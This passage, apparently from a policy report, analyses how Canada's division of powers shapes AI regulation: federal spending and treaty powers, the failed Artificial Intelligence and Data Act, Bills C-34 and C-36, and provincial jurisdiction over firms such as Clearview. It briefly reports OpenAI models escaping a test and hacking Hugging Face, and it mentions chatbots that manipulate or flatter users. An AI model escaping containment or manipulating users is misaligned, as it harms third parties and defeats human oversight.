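Parliament can spend money on subjects it cannot regulate. In Policy Options, Pelletier wrote that the federal government could one day use this spending power to support its work on AI. He distinguished spending from making rules, and that distinction is the main limit on using the power for the sample law.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is an example of what the federal government can achieve through spending. The government created it in November 2024 with $50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The institute, an office within the industry department, funds outside researchers and has the National Research Council carry out government projects, including work on evaluating models. It also works with companies by agreement and has signed a memorandum of understanding with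 Cohere, a Toronto developer of large language models. Such agreements can give the institute access to models, but developers can legally refuse to sign them.

The national AI strategy promised $50 million to expand the institute. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called it "another $50 million" in November 2026 (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). However, Counsel Public Affairs, a consultancy, lists the sum as money from the 2024 budget, so the institute's total funding may not have doubled.

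Subsidies give the government more leverage. The 2024 budget set aside $2 billion for AI computing, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The government could give computing time only to developers that test their models and report incidents. Under the national strategy, the government also plans to become an "anchor customer" of Canadian AI companies and sometimes to buy shares in them. A purchasing contract could require a safety plan, independent tests and the right to suspend the service. If a company broke these terms, the government could end the contract or claim damages, but could not impose the sample law's fines.

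The federal government could also pay provinces to pass matching AI statutes. It uses this method for health care, where provinces that let doctors charge patients extra for insured services lose some federal money. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that withholding a federal grant from a province is not the same as regulating the subject the grant paid for. A province could still refuse the money, and few provinces would change their laws for a small grant.

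Parliament cannot turn a compulsory scheme into a spending programme by attaching money to it. In January 1937 the Privy Council struck down a federal unemployment insurance statute that required workers and employers to contribute. Lord Atkin accepted that Parliament could raise money and spend it, but held that the statute was about insurance and employment, which were provincial subjects. A 1940 constitutional amendment gave Parliament power over unemployment insurance.

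### The Labour Conventions decision

On the same day, Lord Atkin delivered a second ruling, which still limits how Canada carries out treaties. In 1935 Parliament had passed statutes on a weekly day of rest, minimum wages and hours of work, which the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference as to whether the Parliament of Canada had legislative jurisdiction* (1936) lists. The statutes carried out conventions of the International Labour Organization, which the Treaty of Versailles set up. The provinces had power over working conditions in most businesses, but the federal government argued that Parliament must be able to keep Canada's promises to other countries.

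The Supreme Court split three to three. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council then struck down all three statutes in *The Attorney General of Canada v The Attorney General of Ontario* (1937), which Canadian lawyers call the Labour Conventions decision. Under it, the federal cabinet can sign and ratify a treaty on any subject, but Parliament can carry it out only where the ordinary division of powers allows. Otherwise cabinet could take over a provincial subject by signing an agreement about it with another country. Atkin wrote that Canada, although it now dealt with foreign countries itself, kept "the watertight compartments which are an essential part of her original structure".

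Section 132 of the constitution gives Parliament power to carry out treaties, but only those that the British Empire made with foreign countries. It did not apply to the labour conventions because Canada had joined them in its own right, and it is of little use today. In 2023 the federal government relied on it to regulate effects on migratory birds, under a 1916 treaty between Britain and the United States that Canada had amended in 1995. The Supreme Court thought it "far from obvious" that the section covered Canada's amendments.

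A drawback of the decision is that Canada can be bound by a treaty that Parliament cannot implement. The law professor Ronald Cheffins, in an older article in the Alberta Law Review, observed that this risk had made Canadian governments cautious about signing treaties. But the opposite rule, which Australia follows, would let cabinet widen Parliament's powers by signing treaties, without the provinces' consent.

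### A binding AI treaty

Suppose Canada ratified a treaty requiring it to control exports of dangerous models, ban the release of models that failed agreed tests, share incident reports within 24 hours, and license every training run above a threshold. Parliament could already control the exports and make releasing a dangerous model a crime, and the federal government could share its own information without a new statute.

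Licensing would be harder, for the same reasons as without a treaty. The federal government would have to justify it under the general trade power or as a national concern, or declare the data centres to be federal works. If a court struck down the licensing law and Alberta refused to pass its own, a company there could lawfully train a model without a licence, and Canada would be in breach of the treaty.

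Canada could reduce this risk by getting the provinces to legislate before it ratifies. Some treaties let a federation join for only some of its regions. Canada joined the United Nations convention on international sales of goods this way, adding provinces as they passed the necessary laws. This works for sales contracts because a missing province does little harm to anyone else. Other countries would be less willing to accept it for AI, since a developer could move to a province that stayed out.

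A treaty gives Parliament no new power, but it can be evidence that a subject falls within an existing one. The majority in the 2021 carbon pricing case treated Canada's international commitments as relevant to whether emissions were a problem beyond provincial borders. An AI treaty with a precise list of dangers would help federal lawyers argue that catastrophic risk from frontier models is a single, distinct matter, though they would still have to prove that the provinces are unable to deal with it themselves.

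### The Paris Call and the Technology Stability Board

Canada's recent international commitments on AI are not binding treaties. On November 9, 2026, it joined Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands in signing a declaration with AI companies, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories.

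Several of the declaration's promises resemble duties in the sample law. The signatories commit to common methods of evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training. This goes further than most existing statutes, but the developers would decide when to use the mechanisms. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". No Canadian statute gives a federal authority general power over frontier models, and signing the declaration did not change that.

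Canada has also proposed a Technology Stability Board. Solomon described it as a forum, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, in which countries would cooperate on testing, evaluation, incident reports and the release of models. The financial board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009, coordinates regulators but cannot make binding law. In Canada, its recommendations on banks go to federal regulators, while many of those on securities need provincial action. If the technology board worked the same way, Canada could help write an international testing standard but would still need a federal or provincial law to impose it on developers.

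### The Impact Assessment Act reference

A drafter might try to combine the narrow powers in one broad statute, since each supports some of the sample law's duties. A law can rest on more than one head of power, but this approach failed for the federal government in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023).

The Act, passed in 2019, covered major projects such as mines and dams. Cabinet listed types of project by regulation, and a company proposing one had to give a federal agency a detailed description. The project was on hold while the agency decided whether to require a full assessment. After an assessment, the minister or cabinet decided whether the project's harmful "effects within federal jurisdiction" were in the public interest. If they were not, the hold became permanent, and a company that ignored it faced large fines.

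Alberta asked its Court of Appeal whether the Act was valid, and a majority held that it was not. In the Supreme Court, the federal government relied on its powers over fisheries and Indigenous peoples, on the old treaty power, and on national concern. The court held most of the Act invalid by five votes to two. Chief Justice Wagner, for the majority, accepted that Parliament could require environmental assessments, but found two faults in how this scheme worked.

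The federal effects did not control the final decision. Wagner gave the example of a mine that might harm fish. Mining is mainly a provincial subject and fisheries are federal, so Parliament may protect the fish. But the Act also required the minister to consider the mine's overall contribution to "sustainability", including its social and economic effects. The minister could therefore examine the whole mine because of a small risk to fish, and then stop it for reasons that had little to do with fish.

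The definition of federal effects was also too broad. It included any change to fish habitat, even a trivial or beneficial one, and any environmental change in another province. The second category let officials stop a project because of its greenhouse gases, and Alberta produced two letters in which federal ministers had called projects unacceptable solely because of their emissions. But the carbon pricing ruling had given Parliament power only over minimum carbon prices, and the government had offered no evidence for a wider national concern.

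Justices Karakatsanis and Jamal would have upheld the whole Act. They thought courts should presume that officials would use their discretion within constitutional limits. The majority replied that a company's right to challenge a particular decision could not save a statute that was itself too broad. Parliament narrowed the Act in 2024.

A combined AI statute could fail in the same way if it required every developer that imported chips, exported a model or received federal money to obey a halt order whenever the regulator thought this was in the public interest. The regulator could then control a developer's whole business because of a single shipment of chips, much as the minister could control the mine because of the fish.

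The ruling is more favourable to registration and incident reports. Wagner held that an assessment scheme may cover many projects at the start, because nobody can know their effects before studying them. Officials may also collect information about matters that Parliament cannot regulate, as long as the final decision concerns federal matters. He was writing about environmental assessment, but federal lawyers could use his reasoning to defend a broad register combined with a narrow power to halt. The register would still have to serve a federal subject.

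A statute would be safer from constitutional challenge if it had separate parts, each with its own powers and remedies. The regulator could refuse an export permit because of a danger abroad, or order a data centre that Parliament had declared a federal work to stop a training run because that run was dangerous. If a court struck down one part, the others could survive. In 2023, the Supreme Court majority upheld the Impact Assessment Act's separate rules for projects that federal authorities carry out or finance on federal land or abroad, because these rules did not depend on the rest of the scheme.

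A law built from these separate powers would also leave gaps. A company could take no federal money, buy chips already in Canada, train a model across several small data centres, and sell it only to Canadian customers. The regulator would then have almost no control over that company, even if its model were as dangerous as any other.

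## Why the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died

The federal government has tried only once to pass a general law on AI, with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill relied on Parliament's powers over trade and criminal law, and its drafters did not claim that AI was a national concern. It spent two and a half years in the House of Commons and never came to a final vote. The division of powers explains much of how the drafters wrote the bill, but there is little evidence that it caused the bill to fail.

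### What the bill required

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced the Act in June 2022 as the last of three statutes in Bill C-27. The other two would have replaced most of PIPEDA, the federal privacy law, and set up a tribunal for privacy cases.

Most of the Act's duties concerned "high-impact" AI systems. A company had to assess whether its system was high-impact and record its reasons. If so, it had to take measures against harm and "biased output", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or disability, and monitor whether those measures worked. It also had to publish a plain description of the system and notify the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

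The bill defined harm as physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. This definition suited problems such as software that sorts job applicants unfairly. An AI attack on a power grid would have counted as harm only to the extent that particular people were injured or suffered losses.

Cabinet would have filled in most of the details by regulation. Scassa lists what the bill left open: what made a system high-impact, what precautions a company had to take, when harm was "material", who could audit a system, and which breaches led to administrative fines. The government called this approach "agile". Scassa objected that agile regulation means letting a regulator learn and adjust its methods, and that moving the rules out of the statute does not do this.

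The regulator would have been the industry minister, whose job also included helping the AI industry grow. The *Joint letter of concern* to Champagne argued that it was inappropriate to leave AI regulation entirely to a department with that mandate.

Companies that broke the main duties faced administrative fines or prosecution, with court fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. A separate part of the Act made it a crime for anyone, in any line of work, to build AI with personal information they knew had been obtained illegally, to release a system with intent to defraud the public, or to knowingly or recklessly release a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did. An individual could go to prison for almost five years for these offences.

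The main duties did not apply to federal government institutions, or to any product or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Scassa pointed out that this exempted even the defence department's recruitment software. Tim McSorley, who coordinates a coalition of 45 civil society groups, called the national security exceptions "unacceptably broad", according to Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation*. The division of powers did not require these exceptions, because defence is a federal subject. In Scassa's view, however, Parliament cannot regulate provincial governments' in-house use of AI.

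### The November 2023 amendments

The original bill had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Champagne introduced the bill, and within a year the government proposed rewriting most of the Act. On November 28, 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the text of the amendments to the House of Commons industry committee, which was studying the bill.

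The amendments replaced the undefined term "high-impact" with a list of seven uses, which cabinet could change by regulation:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring and pay
- decisions about who receives a service and at what cost
- identifying people, or judging their behaviour or state of mind, from biometric data
- moderating and ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services
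- decisions by courts and tribunals
- police work

Separate rules applied to general-purpose systems of any size. Before a company first offered one, it had to assess the harms that could result from any foreseeable use, take precautions, and test whether the precautions worked. A qualified third party had to check that it had done so. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company had to make its best efforts to let the public recognise the output as AI-generated.

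Whoever ran the system afterwards had to watch for serious harm. If harm occurred, or the safeguards proved ineffective, the operator had to shut the system down until it had fixed the problem, and report to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. According to Champagne's letter, this included near misses.

The amendments would have let the Commissioner enter business premises, order audits and test models. But the Commissioner would still have worked inside the industry department, and the minister would have kept the power to issue the most important orders. The minister could have made a company stop offering a general-purpose system if he had reasonable grounds to believe that it posed a risk of imminent and serious harm.

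With these changes, the Act came close to the sample law on testing, incident reports and the withdrawal of models. It still provided for no register of developers and no power to stop a training run.

### How the drafters used federal powers

Clause 4 gave the Act two purposes. The first was "to regulate international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems" by setting common requirements across Canada. The second was to prohibit conduct that "may result in serious harm to individuals or harm to their interests". The drafters based the first purpose on the trade power and wrote the second to resemble a criminal law, which needs a prohibition aimed at a public evil. "Harm to their interests" is a weak description of such an evil because it could include almost any loss.

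The drafters then limited the main duties to people carrying out a "regulated activity". According to Guilmain's guide to the Act, this covered designing, developing, offering or managing an AI system, and processing data about human activities for use in one, but only "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce".

On Scassa's reading, the Act would not have applied to a Montreal company that built software to rank job applicants and had customers only in Quebec, even if the software discriminated against women. A single customer in Ontario would have brought the company under the Act. A hospital that wrote triage software for its own use would have been outside it. Clause 4's prohibition on serious harm would not have changed these results, because the main duties applied only to regulated activities.

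The November amendments dropped the term "regulated activity", but a new section 5.1 still limited the main part of the Act to systems and models offered or used in cross-border trade. Champagne's letter gave practical reasons for the change. Companies would not have to show compliance during research and development, and the Act would match European rules more closely. The change also put the Act on firmer constitutional ground, because selling a model to another province is clearly trade, while designing one may not be. But the government gave up control over dangerous models still in the laboratory.

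The list of seven uses created a different constitutional risk. Provinces regulate most employment, hospitals and policing, and they run most courts. A provincial lawyer could have cited the list as evidence that the Act was about these subjects and not about trade in software. The government answered that the duties fell on companies that sold systems across borders, not on the hospitals or police forces that bought them. That answer works for suppliers, but it is less convincing for a private company that runs its own hiring system, because the amended Act would have regulated how that company supervised its hiring decisions.

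### Three readings of the bill's constitutional basis

In 2023, before the November amendments, Scassa, researchers at the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, and the law professor Benoît Pelletier each assessed the bill's constitutional basis.

Scassa thought that the trade power was the "backbone" of the Act and that the appeal to criminal law was circular. The offences punished people for neglecting their duties, and those duties arose only from cross-border trade, so the criminal law power did not extend the Act to anyone else. Scassa is right about the main duties, but the circularity only limited their reach. It did not make them invalid, because Parliament can write a criminal prohibition narrower than its power allows. The criticism does not apply to the three general offences, which had no trade limit. Punishing someone who recklessly releases a dangerous system that then injures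 people is ordinary criminal law.

The Schwartz Reisman researchers told Canadian Lawyer that the bill showed "a posture of jurisdictional caution". They thought the federal trade and commerce power was too narrow to support the regulations the bill would require. Isaac Gazendam called the bill's basis in the criminal law power "precarious" because the bill left so much to regulations and official discretion, and he expected any challenge to focus on it. He may have been too pessimistic about delegation in general, but the original bill, unlike the statute upheld in *Hydro-Québec*, left its key term undefined.

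Pelletier, writing in Policy Options, considered the bill a valid use of both powers. He called its AI provisions "very timid" and thought they left Quebec and the other provinces plenty of room to act. His opinion carries some weight because he rejected the broader claim based on national concern. But he reached it without testing the duties one by one, and he did not address the delegation problem that worried Gazendam.

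Commentators also disagreed about which branch of the trade power the bill used. Scassa wrote that the government was asserting its "general trade and commerce jurisdiction". The Schwartz Reisman researchers thought the government had chosen the cross-border branch. Pelletier cited section 91(2) without naming a branch.

The bill's wording supports the researchers. The general branch would have let Parliament regulate sales within one province, just as the anti-spam law covers emails sent within one province, so a drafter relying on it would have had no reason to limit each duty to cross-border trade. Only the phrase about common requirements "applicable across Canada" suggests a general scheme. In court, a government relying on the general branch would have had to explain why a scheme for the whole economy left out companies that sold only in their own province.

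### From first reading to prorogation

Champagne introduced Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022. The Speaker ruled that members should vote separately on the AI part because it dealt with a different subject from the privacy parts. The House approved all the parts in principle at second reading on April 24, 2023, and the bill went to the industry committee.

Champagne testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on September 26, 2023, and described amendments he had not yet put in writing. Two days later the committee passed a motion asking for the drafts. The committee's *Evidence* (2023) shows that it was still holding hearings on the bill on November 2, almost four weeks before the text of the AI amendments arrived. Witnesses that autumn therefore had to comment on a version the government had already said it would change.

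In 2024 the committee began considering amendments, starting with the privacy part. From late September, an unrelated dispute over documents about a federal green technology fund blocked nearly all other business in the House. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session and every bill that has not passed. This prorogation also ended the committee's study, according to Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026).

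The bill had been before Parliament for almost 31 months. The vote at second reading came after ten months, and Champagne testified five months later. The committee spent the last fifteen months hearing witnesses and working on amendments.

### What stopped the bill

The immediate cause was prorogation, which ended the bill without a vote to defeat it. But prorogation does not explain why the bill was still in committee after so long, or why the government did not bring the AI part back after winning the April 2025 election.

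The delay had several causes, and there is strong evidence that poor consultation was one of them. Scassa notes that the government had not discussed the Act with the public before introducing it. The prime minister's December 2021 instructions to Champagne mentioned AI only in connection with standards, innovation and research. Scassa recommended scrapping the Act and starting again with a proper consultation. The Assembly of First Nations and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce both asked for more consultation.

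The government replied that its officials had held more than 300 meetings, according to The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations*. Andrew Clement, a University of Toronto professor, was not satisfied with the list of meetings that Champagne submitted. Meetings held after a bill has been introduced give people less influence over its basic design. The lawsuit in the headline concerned consultation, not whether AI was a federal or provincial subject. It would have faced a serious obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that ministers have no enforceable duty to consult Indigenous peoples while developing legislation.

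The best evidence that the bill was vague comes from Champagne, who acknowledged in his own letter that stakeholders and members of Parliament had most consistently asked for more clarity. The amendments provided much of that clarity, but they were long and arrived late, so the committee had a largely new statute to study.

Bundling the Act with privacy reform made this worse. The joint letter asked the government to remove the AI part so that the committee would have enough time for the privacy provisions. *Bill C-36* (2026), by the law firm Fasken, states that bundling slowed the combined bill's progress. The AI part had to wait while the committee worked through privacy amendments. The committee adopted many of these, and the government has since reused some of them.

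Industry's effect on the bill's text is clearer than its effect on the outcome. Developers objected to being responsible for what customers did with their systems, and other businesses wanted definitions that matched foreign rules. The amendments gave them separate duties for each role, closer alignment with Europe, and an exemption during research. Some prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted the bill passed quickly. Companies' complaints may have added to the delay, but they are not evidence that industry killed the bill.

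Constitutional doubt is the least convincing explanation for the Act's failure. Champagne grouped his amendments under five headings, and none concerned federal powers. The Schwartz Reisman researchers wanted a different constitutional basis, but section 5.1 tied the Act more closely to the one they had criticised. No province had challenged the bill in court, and Pelletier, who defended provincial power, thought it was valid.

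The constitutional division of powers shaped the bill's two purposes in clause 4, its limit to cross-border trade and its treatment of provincial governments. The gaps left by these limits may have lost the bill some support, but its critics complained mainly about consultation, unclear definitions, the minister's conflicting roles and the national security exclusion. The government could have fixed all of these without additional constitutional power.

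The decision not to revive the Act was political. Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, and the next month he said the government would focus more on the economic benefits of AI and less on regulating it. The constitution had not changed since the Act was proposed in 2022, and the government later introduced new bills on privacy and online safety.

### The 2026 strategy, "AI for All"

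The government released its national strategy, *AI for All*, on June 4, 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes trust as its "north star" and reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. But the strategy's legal commitments are to new privacy and online safety laws. Fasken noted its "conspicuous silence on AI legislation". According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), the strategy instead signalled targeted laws for AI risks.

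For the most capable models, the government promises to "proactively work with frontier AI companies" and other countries against cyber and national security threats. It also plans a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products, support for technical standards, and more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. None of these measures requires a developer to let anyone test its model, and the federal government can take most of them without a head of power over AI.

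### Bill C-34 and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous year because of violent content but had not told the police. The case gave Canadians who had associated AI safety with biased software or distant catastrophes a reason to ask what a chatbot company should do when a user seems dangerous.

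On June 10 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It covers social media and AI chatbots with more users than a threshold the government has yet to set. A chatbot company would have to reduce the risk that its product communicates harmful content, such as incitement to violence. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), the company would also need crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

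The shooting probably helped bring chatbots into the bill. The government's previous online harms bill, introduced in 2024, focused on social media. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* records that an expert group met again soon after the shooting, from March to May 2026, to advise on new issues. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill before a committee, although he was speaking about hate on online platforms in general.

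The chatbot rules also respond to problems that have little to do with a school shooting. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the "harmful behaviour" that companies would have to guard against. This includes chatbots posing as humans or licensed professionals, and chatbots manipulating users into an emotional attachment that leads them to withdraw from other people.

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and issue orders with the force of a Federal Court order. Companies would have to publish digital safety plans. Those that broke the law could be fined up to $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater, but nobody could be imprisoned.

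Bill C-34 leaves a great deal to later regulations, as the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act did. Torys counts more than 30 separate regulation-making powers in C-34, and *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the government for deferring dozens of key issues. Yet C-34 reached a committee less than five months after its introduction, while C-27 took ten. The Liberals now have a majority in the House, which they lacked in 2022. Leaving key issues to regulations is evidently not enough to stop a bill that a majority government wants to pass.

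C-34 was not yet law as of December 5, 2026. The heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

The Department of Justice's Charter statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), covers rights but not the division of powers. The bill's design suggests that the government would rely mainly on the general trade and commerce power. The bill sets up one national scheme under a federal agency, with published plans, compliance orders and fines. As with spam, a province without rules could become a base for services that reach the whole country. The bill is vulnerable under that power because it singles out a few kinds of business.

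Parts of C-34 could also be criminal law, especially the rules on child sexual exploitation and incitement to violence. In the argument over how to define hate, the government has told the Conservatives that C-34 is not criminal legislation, according to MediaPolicy.ca. That statement would not bind a court, which can treat a prohibition backed only by a fine as criminal law, but a company challenging C-34 would quote it.

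Federalism has also limited what C-34 can do. A doctor from a Toronto children's hospital told the committee that the rules should come with education about online life and better mental health services for young people, but provinces control most education and mental health services. A court challenge, however, is more likely to be about freedom of expression than federalism, and to target the ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

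### Bill C-36 on privacy

Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on June 15, 2026. It keeps much of the privacy part of C-27 but not the AI part. According to Fasken, it would give people a right to an explanation when an automated system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision about them that has a legal or similarly significant effect. They could also make their case to an employee who can review the decision. But the bill would make it easier for companies to train AI models on publicly accessible personal information without consent.

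Bill C-36 has the most familiar constitutional basis of the three bills. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) notes that it applies to personal information that organisations handle "in the course of commercial activities". PIPEDA has the same limit, and like PIPEDA, the bill would presumably rest on the general trade power. It also covers some employees' information, as PIPEDA does for workers in federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines.

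According to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026), the fate of C-36 still depended on the autumn session in mid-September. The bill also depends on C-34, because it would give private-sector privacy enforcement to the commission that C-34 creates. The government has separated privacy from AI regulation, but has again tied privacy reform to a contested bill.

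### What the new bills leave out

C-36 contains none of the sample law's duties on frontier developers, though its rules on personal data would affect how those developers train models. C-34 comes closer, but it is about how chatbots affect their users. The failed Act, with the 2023 amendments, covered more of the sample law than either bill.

| Sample-law duty | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with the 2023 amendments | Bill C-34's chatbot rules |
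|---|---|---|
| Register with a regulator | No register | No register of model developers |
| Publish a safety plan and test before release | Written risk policies, which the Commissioner could demand; tests of safeguards before first release | Public plan on harmful content and behaviour; no required tests for catastrophic abilities |
| Report serious incidents | Report to the Commissioner after serious harm or when safeguards fail | Disclose reports of harmful content and behaviour, and the company's response |
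| Obey orders to halt training or withdraw a model | Order to stop offering or running a system; no power over training | Compliance orders; no power over training |
| Face penalties | Administrative fines and criminal offences, some with prison terms | Fines only |

Some AI safety advocates welcomed C-34 anyway. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step but thought its effect would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted the government to do more about chatbots that flatter their users, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026).

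The largest gap is in what happens before a company offers a model to the public. C-34 would not have applied to the OpenAI models that escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, because they were not talking to users of a chatbot service. It would also be a poor fit for models that a company used only internally or whose weights a developer released for others to run. The amended Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would not have covered the escape either, because section 5.1 excluded models still in development. But it would have required a developer to test its safeguards before putting a general-purpose model on the market.

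## What Canada's provinces can regulate

A province could fill some of the gaps in the federal bills without any special power over AI. It could use its powers over property and civil rights (section 92(13) of the Constitution Act, 1867) and over local and private matters (section 92(16)). In Administrative Law Matters, Daly and Mancini cite the law professor Malcolm Lavoie, who reads the first power as covering private law in general, meaning the rules for dealings between people or businesses. They suspect its proper scope is somewhat narrower.

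Provincial law already determines who pays when a chatbot gives bad advice. According to *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Baker McKenzie, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline refused the claim, and in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held it liable for negligent misrepresentation. Parliament regulates airlines, but the ordinary provincial law of negligence still applied to what Air Canada told its customers.

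Provinces also regulate most employers, consumer sales and the professions. Their human rights laws forbid discriminatory hiring whether a manager or a program sorts the applications, and their law societies can discipline a lawyer who cites cases a chatbot invented. Health Canada, a federal department, decides whether a company may sell diagnostic software as a medical device, but the province, which funds and oversees the hospitals, can decide whether they use it.

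### Quebec's and Ontario's AI rules

Quebec has the most demanding provincial rule on automated decisions. The rule comes from Law 25, a 2021 statute that overhauled the province's privacy laws, and it took effect in September 2023. A business that uses personal information to make a decision about someone entirely by machine must tell the person so by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must explain what information it used and the main factors behind the decision. The person must also have a chance to make their case to an employee who can review it. A business that breaks the rule faces an administrative fine of up to $10 million or 2% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

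A lender falls outside the rule if its staff properly review each recommendation from its software, so disputes are likely over staff who approve whatever the software recommends. Bill C-36 would cover recommendations as well as decisions. According to Baker McKenzie, Quebec's privacy regulator issued guidance in 2025 on software that manages workers, warning that employers could face investigations and penalties.

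Since January 1, 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Employers do not have to explain how the software works or test it for bias.

Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act in 2024. The Act lets the government require public bodies, including hospitals, universities and municipalities, to disclose their use of AI and manage its risks. The government brought the cyber security provisions into force in January 2025, but not those on AI. In January 2026, *Canada's AI Coordination Gap* (Naglie, 2026) still described the AI requirements as a matter for future directives and regulations. Meanwhile, Ontario's ministries and provincial agencies follow a directive on responsible AI use that took effect in December 2024.

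Other provinces have done less. *Variant Influences On Canada's Coming AI Law* (Durell, 2026) lists a generative AI policy in British Columbia and guidelines for government employees in Saskatchewan. Alberta's privacy commissioner has recommended that the province create its own AI framework, in line with the European Union's AI Act. None of these measures requires a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

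### Could a province enact the sample law?

Ontario could probably apply most of the sample law to a Toronto developer such as Cohere. Features such as a register and continuing supervision make the law hard to defend as federal criminal law, but they are ordinary tools of provincial business regulation. Provinces already license securities dealers and insurance agents and make them report to a regulator. Ontario could impose registration, safety plans, tests and incident reports in the same way. Section 92(15) lets it enforce its own valid laws with fines or imprisonment, so it could also enact the fifth duty.

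But a court might decide that a provincial law against mass-casualty weapons is really criminal law, as the Supreme Court decided about Nova Scotia's abortion statute in 1993. A provincial drafter would therefore present the law as a measure to protect workers, customers and property. The province may still aim to prevent crime. In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld an Ontario statute that lets the government take property linked to crime. Police had found $29,020 in cash in the car of a man who had not been charged with any offence connected to the money. The court held that a province can use property law to make crime less profitable.

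A halt order would be valid on similar grounds if the computers were in Ontario, since a province can close an unsafe factory. Ontario would lose this control if Parliament declared the data centre a federal work. A developer could also move the training run to Manitoba. Federal lawyers would cite that possibility as evidence of provincial inability, but it would not make Ontario's law invalid.

### The "sufficient connection" rule

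The larger problem is that a province may legislate only for matters within its territory, and few frontier developers are in Canada. In *Unifund* (2003), an Ontario insurer paid benefits to an Ontario couple injured in a road accident in British Columbia, then tried to use an Ontario statute to recover the money from British Columbia's public car insurer. The Supreme Court refused to apply the statute because the public insurer had too little connection to Ontario. Whether a connection is sufficient depends on the relationship between the province, the subject of the law and the person it would regulate. Judges also consider respect for other governments ("order") and fairness to the outsider.

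In *Sharp* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this test after Quebec's securities regulator accused four British Columbia residents of a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which promoters talk up a share and sell it before the price collapses. The scheme had links to Montreal and affected investors in Quebec. The court held that Quebec's law could apply to the four men. It reasoned that several regulators may act against the same cross-border scheme, so Quebec did not have to show a closer connection than British Columbia had.

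The Clearview litigation extends this reasoning to an AI company. Clearview AI, an American firm, copies photographs of faces from public websites and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police. It had collected over three billion images by 2017 and 30 billion by 2023. The privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia investigated it jointly, and the company stopped marketing its service in British Columbia in July 2020. In December 2021 the British Columbia commissioner prohibited it from offering the service there and ordered it to make its best efforts to stop collecting images of residents' faces without consent and to delete those it had.

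On February 18, 2026, three judges of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously rejected Clearview's argument that the province had no power over a company that had left (*Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, 2026). Justice Iyer held that a company cannot escape a regulator's order about its past conduct by withdrawing from the province. She also found that Clearview had a sufficient connection to British Columbia after July 2020, when it no longer sought customers there, because its business depended on collecting images of faces from everywhere and it maintained that it could not exclude the province.

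Clearview warned that, on this reasoning, collecting a single photograph of one resident would bring a foreign company under provincial law. Iyer replied that the case concerned systematic collection on a very large scale. Her answer does not settle how much collection is enough for provincial law to apply, but it makes the ruling narrower than Clearview feared.

In Alberta, Justice Feasby reached the same result on jurisdiction in May 2025. He relied on the firm's marketing to Alberta police and the likelihood that it had collected images from servers in the province, according to Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*. He also found that Alberta's consent rules limited freedom of expression too much. Blakes' *Alberta court expands scope of the publicly available exception to consent requirement* explains that companies may now use information that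 people post online without privacy settings for any reasonable purpose. A provincial AI law can therefore apply to a foreign company and still violate the Charter.

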